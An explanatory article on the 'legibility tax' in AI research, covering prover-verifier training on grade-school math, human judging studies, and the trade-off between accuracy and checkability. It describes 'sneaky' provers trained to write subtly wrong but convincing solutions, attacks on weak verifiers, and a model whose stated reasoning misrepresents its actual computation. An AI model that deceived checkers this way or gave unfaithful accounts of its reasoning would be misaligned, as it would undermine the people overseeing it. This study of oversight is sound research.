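# The legibility tax: what it costs in accuracy to make AI answers checkable

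## Checkable answers and the idea of a tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a language model loses when developers train it to write solutions that others can check, compared with the same model trained only to get right answers. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can tell from a solution's text whether it is correct. The term "legibility tax" comes from an experiment on grade-school math that OpenAI researchers published in 2024. The worry is that if the most accurate models write solutions that are hard to check, people who want checkable solutions may have to accept more wrong ones.

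*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), which reports the experiment, includes a sample of what the human judges saw. In the problem, a pink frog weighs 50 pounds. A blue beetle and a green toad weigh the same as the frog, a yellow snake weighs 10 pounds more, and a red bird weighs 20 pounds less. If a container weighs 20 pounds empty, how much does it weigh with one of each animal inside?

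A short solution could add the frog, the beetle and the toad to get 150 pounds, then the snake's 60 and the bird's 30 to get 240, and finally the container to get 260. Anyone can check that in a few seconds. The solution in the sample also arrives at 260, but it states that the pink frog "is a green toad", and it ends in one long chain of equations. The chain lists all six weights, adds the last two, rewrites the list with the subtotal in place, and repeats this until one number is left. Every sum is right, but to confirm that, a judge has to work through four shrinking copies of the same addition in the 45 seconds that Kirchner and colleagues allowed.

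Both solutions are correct in the sense used in this literature: the final answer matches the known one. They differ in how easily a reader can check them, and neither necessarily gives a true account of how the model reached its answer. For example, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced the internal computation by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its output described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is correct arithmetic and easy to check, but it is a false account of the model's computation.

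Researchers usually call this truthfulness "faithfulness". *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) defines faithfulness as how far a model uses the reasoning it writes, and legibility as how comprehensible that reasoning is. The paper regards the two as highly related, and perhaps they often occur together, but a reader cannot infer one from the other. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared two remarks from a model's work on a competition geometry problem. In both, the model wondered whether it had made a mistake, and the two remarks look equally important to a reader. They then restarted the model many times from each point and counted how often it reached its original, correct answer. The earlier remark made no difference, but the later one, which uncovered a sign error in the placement of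 a point, raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%.

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately set faithfulness aside. They define legibility as what lets a reader verify a solution without considering how the model reasoned about it, and they hold that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That seems right for someone who wants to know whether a sum is correct, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to know what the model is doing.

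Checkability also depends on who does the checking. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He had produced it with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code within a day and that several independent proof checkers had confirmed it. But mathematicians can barely read the proof, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge published no version in ordinary language and estimated that one would run to 60,000 pages. A claim that a solution is legible is therefore incomplete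 unless it specifies the reader. Lean also helps only when someone can state the question in a formal language. Most of what people ask language models can't be stated that way, so only people and other models can judge the answers.

### Graders, provers and verifiers

Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Researchers improve the chain of thought with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and receives a numerical reward, and training then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The simplest reward depends only on the final answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a model this way. The model made four attempts at each problem, and a program extracted the final answer from each attempt and assigned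 a reward of 1 if it was mathematically equivalent to the known answer and 0 if it was not.

This is correctness-only training, and it can make answers more accurate. In one of Kim and Lee's samples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. Asked for the total, their model at first answered 126, which left out yesterday's books. After training it answered 168. But the reward depends only on the final answer. Both solutions to the frog problem would earn a 1, and so would gibberish that ended in 260. Training therefore strengthens whatever writing habits accompany right answers, whether or not anyone can follow them.

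Research on the legibility tax uses two models, because rewarding checkable writing requires something to check it. The prover writes solutions. The verifier, usually a much smaller model, reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Researchers tell the prover either to be "helpful", which means writing a correct and convincing solution, or to be "sneaky", which means writing a wrong but convincing one.

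The experiment includes a sneaky role because a judge that has seen only honest mistakes is easy to fool. OpenAI's summary of the experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), illustrates this with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. An early sneaky solution follows the correct steps until the last line, where it gives 5 times 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, makes Shawna 15, and concludes that the father is 75. Every multiplication in the later solution is correct. The error is a misreading of the problem, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

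With these roles in place one can say more exactly what checkability requires. It has two parts:

1. Completeness: the verifier accepts correct solutions.
2. Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it.

Neither completeness nor soundness is much use alone, because a verifier can be perfectly complete by accepting everything or perfectly sound by rejecting everything. Achieving both also depends on the prover, which has to write so that the verifier can tell a correct solution from a convincing but incorrect one.

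Definitions of checkability in the literature differ on whether the model must also be accurate. Kirchner and colleagues include correctness in completeness, requiring the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept every solution. Kim and Lee object that this mixes two separate properties, since a model may get some problems wrong while giving perfectly checkable solutions to the others. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever its answer is correct. A model can then be fully checkable but not very accurate, which makes their definition more natural for asking how much accuracy is lost by making answers checkable.

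No actual pair of language models fully meets either definition, so Kirchner and colleagues ask only that the helpful prover is usually right, that the verifier recognises most of the prover's correct solutions, and that the verifier seldom accepts wrong solutions from attackers with limited training. They add that checkability need not capture everything people want from legibility. It is a formal stand-in, and experiments are needed to test whether a small model's verdicts track what people find easy to check.

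### Why weaker judges matter

Weak judges matter because there is no stronger judge for the most capable model, and the people who answer for its use do not become cleverer with each new release. Kirchner and colleagues compare this to the courts, which societies ask to publish written opinions so that others can examine the grounds of a decision. They also imagine a superhumanly capable and poorly aligned system (one whose aims diverge from those of its developers) that writes very efficient code nobody can follow. The people in charge could run the code, but they could not tell whether it did only what they had asked for.

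Researchers use small models in place of those people. Small models are cheaper than human judges, developers already use them to grade the output of other models, and experimenters can vary the gap in ability between prover and verifier, which is hard to do with humans. Researchers hope that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Much of the work on scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, depends on the same assumption. It will not hold everywhere. Kirchner and colleagues note that people recognise a face at once but can hardly explain why it belongs to a particular person, and a verifier has nothing to read when no written justification exists.

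Weaker models also read stronger models' reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point to safety monitoring, where a weaker model may have to judge a stronger one's reasoning, and to distillation, where developers train a small model on a large one's output. They argue that in both cases the weak model's performance increasingly depends on how legible the strong model's reasoning is.

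### Leike's three taxes

Kirchner and colleagues took the word "tax" from an essay by Jan Leike, one of their co-authors, who worked at OpenAI at the time. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike (2022) defines an alignment tax as any additional cost of aligning an AI system, and divides these costs into three kinds.

There is a performance tax on a capability when the more aligned model does worse at it than the unaligned model. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, such as researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT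 was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 this was about nine months, and by 2022 Leike thought three months would be enough.

These taxes matter because they discourage developers from using the methods that incur them. Suppose several companies have equally capable pretrained models, and one aligns its model more carefully but loses some performance as a result. Customers who care about the lost capability can easily switch to a competitor, so Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 came out with more conservative safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and its rivals were used more widely. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways too. The argument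 also applies to a monopolist, since a weaker model would be worth less to its customers.

The tax can be negative. Leike notes that alignment training has sometimes raised scores on standard benchmarks, and that benchmarks miss much of what makes a model useful. On prompts from OpenAI's testing site, human evaluators on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Legibility might work similarly, since a customer who has to check each answer may prefer a model that is slightly less accurate but much easier to check.

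Leike also describes a use of AI for which performance taxes matter less: automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on the alignment problem and do not have to win customers. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget without a tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. Leike thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the figures. Delay would still matter, because alignment research has to keep pace with the models, and the calculation fails if the tax compounds from one generation of models to the next. It also assumes that developers can make up for lost performance with extra computing, the cost of which is Leike's proposed measure of the loss. A large budget is of little help if no amount of computing restores the accuracy.

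### The legibility tax as a performance tax

In Leike's terms, the legibility tax is a performance tax. The capability is solving problems correctly, Z is the model's accuracy after correctness-only training, and Z′ is its accuracy after training to be checkable. Leike compares the aligned model with the pretrained model it started from, whereas the legibility tax compares two models that have both had further training. A model can therefore improve considerably while it learns to be checkable and still have a legibility tax, because correctness-only training would have improved it more. This happened in OpenAI's experiment, where the tax would have been negative if measured from the starting model.

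The word "tax" covers both the claim that training only for correctness harms legibility and the claim that training for legibility reduces accuracy. These claims need different evidence. The harm to legibility can be shown only by having people or models try to check solutions, while comparing test scores is enough to show the loss of accuracy.

Either claim could hold without the other. If models stayed readable however hard their developers trained them for right answers, nobody would need to train for legibility, and any accuracy lost by doing so would not matter in practice. Kim and Lee's library problem is a small example, since their model's working was still easy to follow after correctness-only training. And if correctness-only training does ruin legibility, some method might still restore it without reducing accuracy. Developers face a trade-off only where both claims are true of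 the same model on the same task.

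## What rewarding only correct answers did to a model's solutions

The evidence that training only for correctness can harm legibility comes mainly from one half of the 2024 experiment on grade-school math. Besides training a model to be checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model only for correctness and paid people to judge this second model's solutions.

### The training run

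The researchers started with a model from the GPT-4 family and trained it lightly on mathematical text that included human-written proofs and derivations, so its solutions initially read roughly like a person's. They then trained it on GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems with known answers, and on 100,000 similar problems that they generated with ChatGPT to avoid a shortage of training data. Some of the generated problems may have wrong answers, but verifiers trained on generated problems did about as well as verifiers trained on real ones.

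A program marked each final answer right or wrong, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model in small steps. In outline, the training maximised

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for each next word have moved from those of the starting model. The weight β was small, and it was the same in all the runs that Kirchner and colleagues compared. This penalty is the only part of the formula that favours human-like writing, and it does so only because the starting model happened to write that way.

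The model became much more accurate, reaching about 80% according to Kim and Lee. Its solutions also grew longer, because it began solving each problem in several ways, one after another. Kirchner and colleagues print samples from 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and they describe the late writing as largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. At 8,000 steps accuracy fell sharply, because the solutions had reached the maximum length the researchers allowed.

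### The human study

For the main study, the researchers took solutions to GSM8K test problems from the starting model and from the model at 3,000 and 7,000 steps. Where possible, they chose one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem from each version. They assigned these at random to 75 contractors, so that each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version. A contractor who accepted every solution would therefore be right only half the time.

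The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. They were told to decide whether the whole solution was valid, to be lenient about language, and to guess if they ran out of time. Each worked for at most four hours, which limited fatigue and practice, and never learned whether their verdicts were right. Kirchner and colleagues discarded the work of four contractors because it was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They collected 15,983 judgements, including judgements of the checkability-trained model's solutions.

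In a pilot study, ten people judged solutions from successive rounds of training over about a month, so if the judges became more skilled or more bored, the solutions would have appeared to change. The main study, which produced the correctness-only results, avoided this problem by presenting solutions in random order.

The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They judged the trained model's solutions less accurately and took longer to reach a correct verdict. OpenAI reported that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

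That figure is a ratio, but the balanced design gives some idea of the underlying error rates. Guessing produces errors half the time, so if the judges did no worse than guess on the later solutions, their error rate on the earlier ones can't have been much above 25%. People using the trained model would not necessarily accept twice as many wrong answers, because half of the solutions in the study were wrong by design, whereas the trained model was wrong only about one time in five. After training, users would see fewer wrong answers but would be worse at spotting them, and the overall effect depends on both.

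### Why hard problems showed it most

Legibility fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve. Kirchner and colleagues report this without explaining it, but one possible explanation is that readers depend less on the text when a problem is easy. Someone who can work out in their head that three books at $4 cost $12 can check a solution by its last line, even if the rest is garbled. On a problem with six steps and a percentage, the same reader has to follow the argument, so garbled writing does much more harm.

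Experiments with model judges support part of this. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges recognised correct solutions more often on easy problems than on hard ones. They tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, so they wrongly rejected correct solutions when their own answer was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake. The OpenAI contractors did not have to solve the problems themselves, but they probably sometimes tried.

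The same experiments suggest that judges could do worse after correctness-only training even if the writing stayed just as clear, because the remaining mistakes may be subtler. The training makes a model stronger, and Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas a strong model may miss one case early on and then reason consistently from the error.

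This probably isn't the whole story, since the checkability-trained model also became more accurate and people could judge its solutions about as well as the starting model's. But its accuracy rose less, so the comparison is inexact. Subtler mistakes should lead judges to accept more wrong solutions, while garbled writing should also lead them to reject more right ones. Separate error rates for correct and incorrect solutions would help distinguish these explanations, but Kirchner and colleagues report a single accuracy that combines the two rates.

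### Did the judges see harder problems?

The way the researchers selected problems could also have made the later solutions harder to judge. They sampled 128 attempts at each problem and excluded problems where the attempts were all right or all wrong, because they could not balance right and wrong attempts on those. This excluded about a third of the problems in a typical round of checkability training.

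The set of excluded problems changes as a model improves. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 128 attempts succeed is p¹²⁸, which is about 0.1% when p is 0.95, 28% when p is 0.99 and 88% when p is 0.999. The rule therefore removes problems that the model solves almost every time, and training increases their number. Training also adds some problems that the starting model never solved, because the trained model begins to solve them. Both changes would make the remaining problems harder at later checkpoints, so judges might do worse on them however the solutions were written. Excluding the same problems at every checkpoint would have prevented this, but the paper does not specify whether that was done.

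The paper's breakdown by model accuracy addresses part of the objection. Kirchner and colleagues divided each checkpoint's data into four groups according to how often that checkpoint solved the problem, and averaged the judges' accuracy within each group. If the later checkpoints had only supplied more problems that are hard for models, the judges should have been equally accurate on all checkpoints at any given level of model accuracy. Instead, the judges' accuracy differed between checkpoints, and the gap was widest where model accuracy was low.

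But the breakdown measures difficulty by each checkpoint's own success rate. The trained model may nearly always solve a problem that the starting model solves half the time, and the problems that the trained model solves half the time are probably harder. Comparing the two models at a 50% success rate therefore still compares different problems. A better test would compare the judgements problem by problem, using only problems that appear at every checkpoint. Even so, differences in difficulty cannot account for writing that the researchers themselves found unintelligible.

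### Length, obscurity and scoring

A 45-second limit penalises long solutions as well as obscure ones. The frog problem and its solution contain more than 200 words, not counting the equations, and someone reading 240 words a minute can read only 180 in 45 seconds. If a solution worked the problem out three times, many judges would have to guess, however clear it was. Judges could have needed extra time for the trained model's solutions because they were longer or because they were harder to follow.

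The researchers' description of the late solutions suggests that obscurity played some part, but the study does not measure how much. A second group of judges with no time limit could have shown whether people could follow the solutions at all, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under time pressure is only one of many ways to measure legibility. The distinction between obscurity and excess length may not matter to a hurried reader, but it matters more to a developer, who could fix the length by asking for shorter solutions.

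The judges were asked whether the whole solution was valid, but the paper defines a correct solution as one with the right final answer. If the researchers scored the verdicts by that definition, rejecting a solution with nonsensical reasoning but the right answer counted as an error. Such a verdict still shows that the solution was hard to check, but it is sensible, and less worrying than accepting a wrong answer.

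### Why training for correctness might harm legibility

The usual explanation has three premises:

1. The reward does not depend on how readable a solution is.
2. Many different texts lead to the same right answer.
3. Extra text may help the model to reach that answer, whether or not a person can follow it.

The first premise is true by design, apart from the small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The samples support the second, since the model gave correct answers both in its early, readable style and in its late, unintelligible one. Together these premises explain why illegible writing was possible, but not why it happened, because a reward that doesn't depend on style doesn't push a model toward illegible writing.

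Drift could explain why rewarding only correct answers made the solutions harder to read. Training strengthens whatever accompanies right answers, so if an odd phrase happens to appear in several successful attempts, the model can start using it regularly. These accidental changes would tend to make the text less clear, because there are many more ways for a text to be garbled than clear.

People disagree about whether this happens by default. In the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one side argues that models' use of words will drift unless developers prevent it, and cites OpenAI's experiment as evidence. The other side replies that good training should discourage garbled text because it is less efficient than plain English, and that a model that starts out writing clearly may continue to do so. The experiment is some evidence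 against that last suggestion, because its model had started from human-written derivations.

Extra text gives a language model more computation before it has to answer, because the model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The text need not mean anything. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that models could learn to use rows of dots in this way on certain problems whose parts can be worked on in parallel. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the same effect in large models without special training. When they put meaningless filler between a set of equations and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. Copying the model's internal state at the filler from one problem to another changed the answer about 35% of the time, so the model was evidently computing something there.

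These results show that unreadable text can help a model, but not that it helped OpenAI's model. Brauer and colleagues gave their models filler in place of written working, while OpenAI's model could already write out its steps. Solving a problem several ways might have helped that model catch mistakes, but the researchers did not test this.

Length can also grow for reasons that have nothing to do with better reasoning. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO itself can lengthen answers. PPO works by minimising a quantity called the loss, which under common settings is roughly proportional to

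−R / (T(1 − λ)),

where T is the number of tokens, R is the reward minus the model's own estimate of its prospects, and λ is a setting below 1. After a wrong answer R is negative, so the loss is positive and a longer text makes it smaller. After a right answer the opposite holds, and a shorter text gives the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, and the loss fell as its answers grew longer.

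*RL in Name Only* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small model trained with a related algorithm. Wrong answers became longer while right ones stayed about the same length, with no sign that longer answers meant better reasoning.

This account fits OpenAI's run only partly. Training should push a model that is right four times out of five towards shorter solutions more than longer ones, yet this model's solutions grew until they hit the length limit. That might mean the extra text was useful, but the growth continued until it reduced accuracy, which would be odd if the model had been adding only text that helped. To test whether the extra text helped, researchers could cut each solution off after its first complete derivation, ask for the answer immediately, and see whether accuracy fell.

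So the experiment tests the argument's conclusion more than its premises. Solutions became harder to judge when the reward did not depend on readability, while the checkability-trained model, whose reward did, kept writing coherently. But the experiment does not show that the illegible text made the model that wrote it more accurate. That matters for the legibility tax, because if the text was useless, removing it should not reduce accuracy.

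Correctness-only training does not always make solutions harder to read. Kim and Lee raised Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, and its working on the library problem stayed readable. But this is weak evidence that legibility survives, because they print only that one solution from the trained model, did not ask people to judge its solutions, and used a method that altered the model only slightly. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports nonsensical phrases in several later models trained on outcomes.

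The harm to legibility also depends on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they could have used an earlier version of the correctness-only model, which would have been less accurate but more legible. They also say they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

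## What training for checkability cost, and why

In the other half of their experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model to write solutions that a small verifier could check. This model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, and this legibility tax has several possible causes.

### The training procedure

The researchers randomly split their training problems into two equal halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier, so that the two models never trained on the same problem. Training then proceeded in rounds, each with two phases:

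1. Verifier training. The researchers sampled solutions to each problem, marked them right or wrong by their final answers, and balanced the two kinds. The verifier then learned to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
2. Prover training. The researchers kept the verifier fixed and trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined the verifier's score with the correctness of the answer. Half the time the prompt assigned the helpful role, and half the time the sneaky one.

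In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation that goes into a model's initial training. Its score V can be any number, and only differences between scores matter. For a right solution z₁ and a wrong solution z₂ to the same problem x, training increased

log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)),

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If one solution scores 2 points higher than the other, for example, the verifier in effect gives an 88% probability that the higher-scoring one is right. A small additional term kept the scores centred near zero.

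A single model played both of the prover's roles, helpful and sneaky. In the helpful role, it was prompted to write a detailed solution that explained every step. In the sneaky role, it was also prompted to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer. The sneaky prompt presented this as a study aid for the user and included a warning of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious.

After each round, the researchers discarded both models' trained weights and restarted from the original ones. They kept only the provers' solutions and added some of them to the verifier's training data for the next round. A trick that fooled one verifier was therefore likely to fail against the next, which had trained on examples of it. In the main run, a round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. According to OpenAI, the whole process ended when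 the sneaky prover could no longer do this.

The verifiers did become harder to fool. To test them, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to attack them, using three different rewards. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4 against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

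### The result

The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and its solutions stayed coherent. The timed human judges became faster and more accurate at checking them. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's.

In OpenAI's samples, the starting model solved the problem about Aliya, Shawna and Shawna's father in two lines of multiplication. The helpful prover from round 5 introduced each quantity before using it, and began by calculating Aliya's age, although the problem gives it as 3. Its solution is tedious, but a hurried reader can follow it easily.

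Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies in a chart. Kim and Lee read it as about 60% for the checkability-trained model and 80% for the correctness-only model, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points. OpenAI describes the same result as checkability training achieving half the improvement of correctness-only training. Together, these descriptions imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems. By Kim and Lee's approximate figures, the checkability-trained model gave twice as many wrong answers as the correctness-only model.

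### Why there should be no tax in theory

The procedure is based on a game for yes-or-no questions introduced in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The verifier tries to answer correctly, while the prover tries to make the verifier answer yes, whether or not that is right. In one illustration, the question is whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends the coordinates of the sign, or of the most plus-like patch if there is no sign, and the verifier looks there and answers yes only if it finds the sign. Checking one spot is easier than searching the whole picture, so a weak verifier can benefit from a prover it has no reason to trust.

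Anil and colleagues found that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt and use any information in the prover's messages to answer no when no is right. The prover's best strategy is then to send messages that reveal nothing, which they call "flood-the-zone". If the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the problem, it can settle on the right answer for that one problem and ignore the prover, so no method of checking emerges. They compared eight orders and proved that only two guarantee complete and sound checking at equilibrium. In both, the verifier commits first and sees the problem afterwards. Checkability training imitates this by training the verifier first in each round.

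The equilibrium here is a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the verifier as leader and the prover as follower. The prover responds as well as it can to the verifier's strategy, and the verifier chooses the strategy that works best given that response.

In Anil and colleagues' game the prover always argues for yes, so it never has to find an answer. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to problems with many possible answers, where the prover has to find the right answer as well as argue for it. This is what makes a loss of accuracy possible. But their Theorem 1 implies that there is no loss under ideal conditions. It assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and that the prover's reward has two properties:

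1. Every solution that fits the prover's role earns more than every solution that does not. In the helpful role, any right solution beats any wrong one.
2. Among solutions that fit the role, those with higher verifier scores earn more.

Under the theorem's assumptions, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is at equilibrium. Completeness here includes correctness, so the helpful prover solves every problem at equilibrium.

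To see why the last point holds, suppose that at equilibrium the helpful prover gets some problem wrong. Since a prover can be any function, there is another prover that differs only in solving this problem correctly. By the first property, this second prover gets a higher reward, whatever scores the verifier gives. The original prover could therefore have done better, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Under the same ideal conditions, a prover trained only for correctness would also solve every problem, so the tax would be zero.

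This step does not depend on the verifier's ability, but the rest of the proof does. Kirchner and colleagues take for granted that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium, and use this to show that it accepts every right solution and rejects every wrong one. Anil and colleagues explicitly assume that a perfect verifier is available. A verifier that already knew every answer would be perfect without needing to read the prover's reasoning, so the theorem offers little assurance about weak judges.

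The equilibrium results are also fragile. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that Anil and colleagues' result can fail when the verifier is allowed to choose randomly between strategies and to make some mistakes. In their counterexample, one problem comes up so often that the verifier minimises its average loss by favouring that problem over the others. A valid way of checking exists, but the players do not settle on it. The counterexample concerns Anil and colleagues' game, not the one in Theorem 1, but OpenAI's verifier also minimised an average loss and made mistakes.

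If the ideal game has no tax, the tax in the experiment must come from some departure from the ideal. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that a real model cannot compute every function and that training may stop short of an equilibrium. A third departure is that the reward they used in the main run lacked the first property.

### A case where proofs cost little

Real models can sometimes prove their answers with little loss of accuracy. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and then prove that its answer was right. For 12 and 18 the answer is 6, and the proof consists of the integers −1 and 1, because −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. This equation shows that any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier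 is a simple program that checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers, so it can't accept a wrong answer.

When Amit and colleagues trained the model only to give answers, it was right 99.8% of the time. The versions that also learned to write proofs were right between 98.6% and 98.9% of the time, a drop of about one percentage point. The best version gave both a right answer and a valid proof for 96.0% of the test pairs.

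This task was much easier than OpenAI's. It involved one kind of calculation with a known form of proof, and the verifier was perfect from the start. The model also gave its answer before the proof, so the proof could not interfere with the calculation. Still, the result shows that a model can be trained to prove its answers without losing 20 points of accuracy.

### The working and the proof were the same text

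Kirchner and colleagues suspect that they limited the prover's accuracy by making its chain of thought serve as its proof. Someone solving a hard problem on paper may make false starts and try a second method as a check before writing out a clean solution. The verifier read all of the reasoning from OpenAI's prover, so trying a second method might lower the prover's score. The researchers therefore think their measured trade-off may be too pessimistic, and they propose having a second model write up the solution. Kim and Lee also suggest that the lack of private reasoning before the proof could be a main cause of the legibility tax.

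Amit and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support. Their most successful version learned to write out intermediate steps of the calculation before each proof, and a program removed these steps before the verifier saw the proof. Writing out the steps raised the share of test pairs with a valid proof from 60.3% to 96.0%. The model had already given its answer by then, so the private working improved only its proofs. The question in OpenAI's experiment is whether private working would have improved the answers.

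Private reasoning might help only a little on grade-school math, because a readable solution already contains most of the necessary working. The problem about Shawna's father takes two multiplications, and a legible solution includes both. But a prover that relied on second attempts to catch its mistakes would lose a lot by writing only the clean version. Researchers could measure the benefit by letting the helpful prover reason privately, showing the verifier only the final write-up, and leaving the rest of the training unchanged.

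### One model learned to be both right and wrong

The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with two prompts, and half of its training rewarded wrong answers. Training the sneaky prover to give wrong answers therefore changed weights that the helpful prover also used. In each round, the helpful prover's accuracy rose and then fell towards the end. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the shared weights may have caused the decline. Kim and Lee saw a similar decline when they repeated the procedure with other models.

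The rule for ending a round may have made this worse. Each round continued until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones, and by then the helpful prover's accuracy had usually fallen from its peak. The human judges saw solutions from this last version. An earlier version might have been more accurate, though probably less convincing to the verifier, because both provers' scores rose throughout the round.

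The helpful prover may also have had less training in giving correct answers. The researchers reset the weights after each round, so the final helpful prover had only one round of training, half of it in the sneaky role. The correctness-only model trained for up to 8,000 steps, all of them for correctness. Some of the legibility tax might therefore disappear if the helpful prover received as much training in its own role as the correctness-only model did.

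Training two separate models would show how much the sharing matters. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifiers, but they report no helpful prover trained alone. However, separate provers might drift further apart in style, which could restore a shortcut that the verifier seems to have lost during training. Helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so if the two differ in style, a verifier can learn to recognise the style without learning to find errors. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell almost perfectly which role had produced a solution, but by the last round it did little better than guess.

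### The reward put persuasion first

Kirchner and colleagues call the reward in their main run "signed relative convincingness". For each problem, the prover wrote a batch of solutions in one role, and the researchers subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. In the helpful role, the reward for a solution with centred score V′ was

- V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer is right;
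- −V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer is wrong;
- −1 if V′ is zero or below, whether the answer is right or wrong.

In the sneaky role, wrong answers earned V′ and right ones −V′, while solutions at or below the average still earned −1.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier gives them scores of 2.0, 1.4, 0.8 and −0.2. The average is 1.0, so the rewards are as follows:

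| Answer | Verifier score | Centred score | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1 |

The persuasive right solution gets the highest reward, as it should. But the persuasive wrong solution gets a higher reward than the unpersuasive right one, and the unpersuasive right solution gets no more than the unpersuasive wrong one. This violates the first property that Theorem 1 requires, so the argument that the helpful prover always gives right answers no longer applies.

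The reward does not favour persuasive errors in general. A wrong solution with a centred score of 1.5 would earn −1.5, less than any right solution can. Wrong solutions do best when they are only slightly above average, where the penalty is close to zero. Below the average, however, the reward does not depend on correctness. If the prover solves a hard problem in an unusual way that the verifier cannot follow, training discourages that solution as strongly as an equally unconvincing mistake. The prover may then give up methods that work but are hard for the verifier to check, and lose accuracy. How often this happens depends on how often the verifier gives right solutions low scores.

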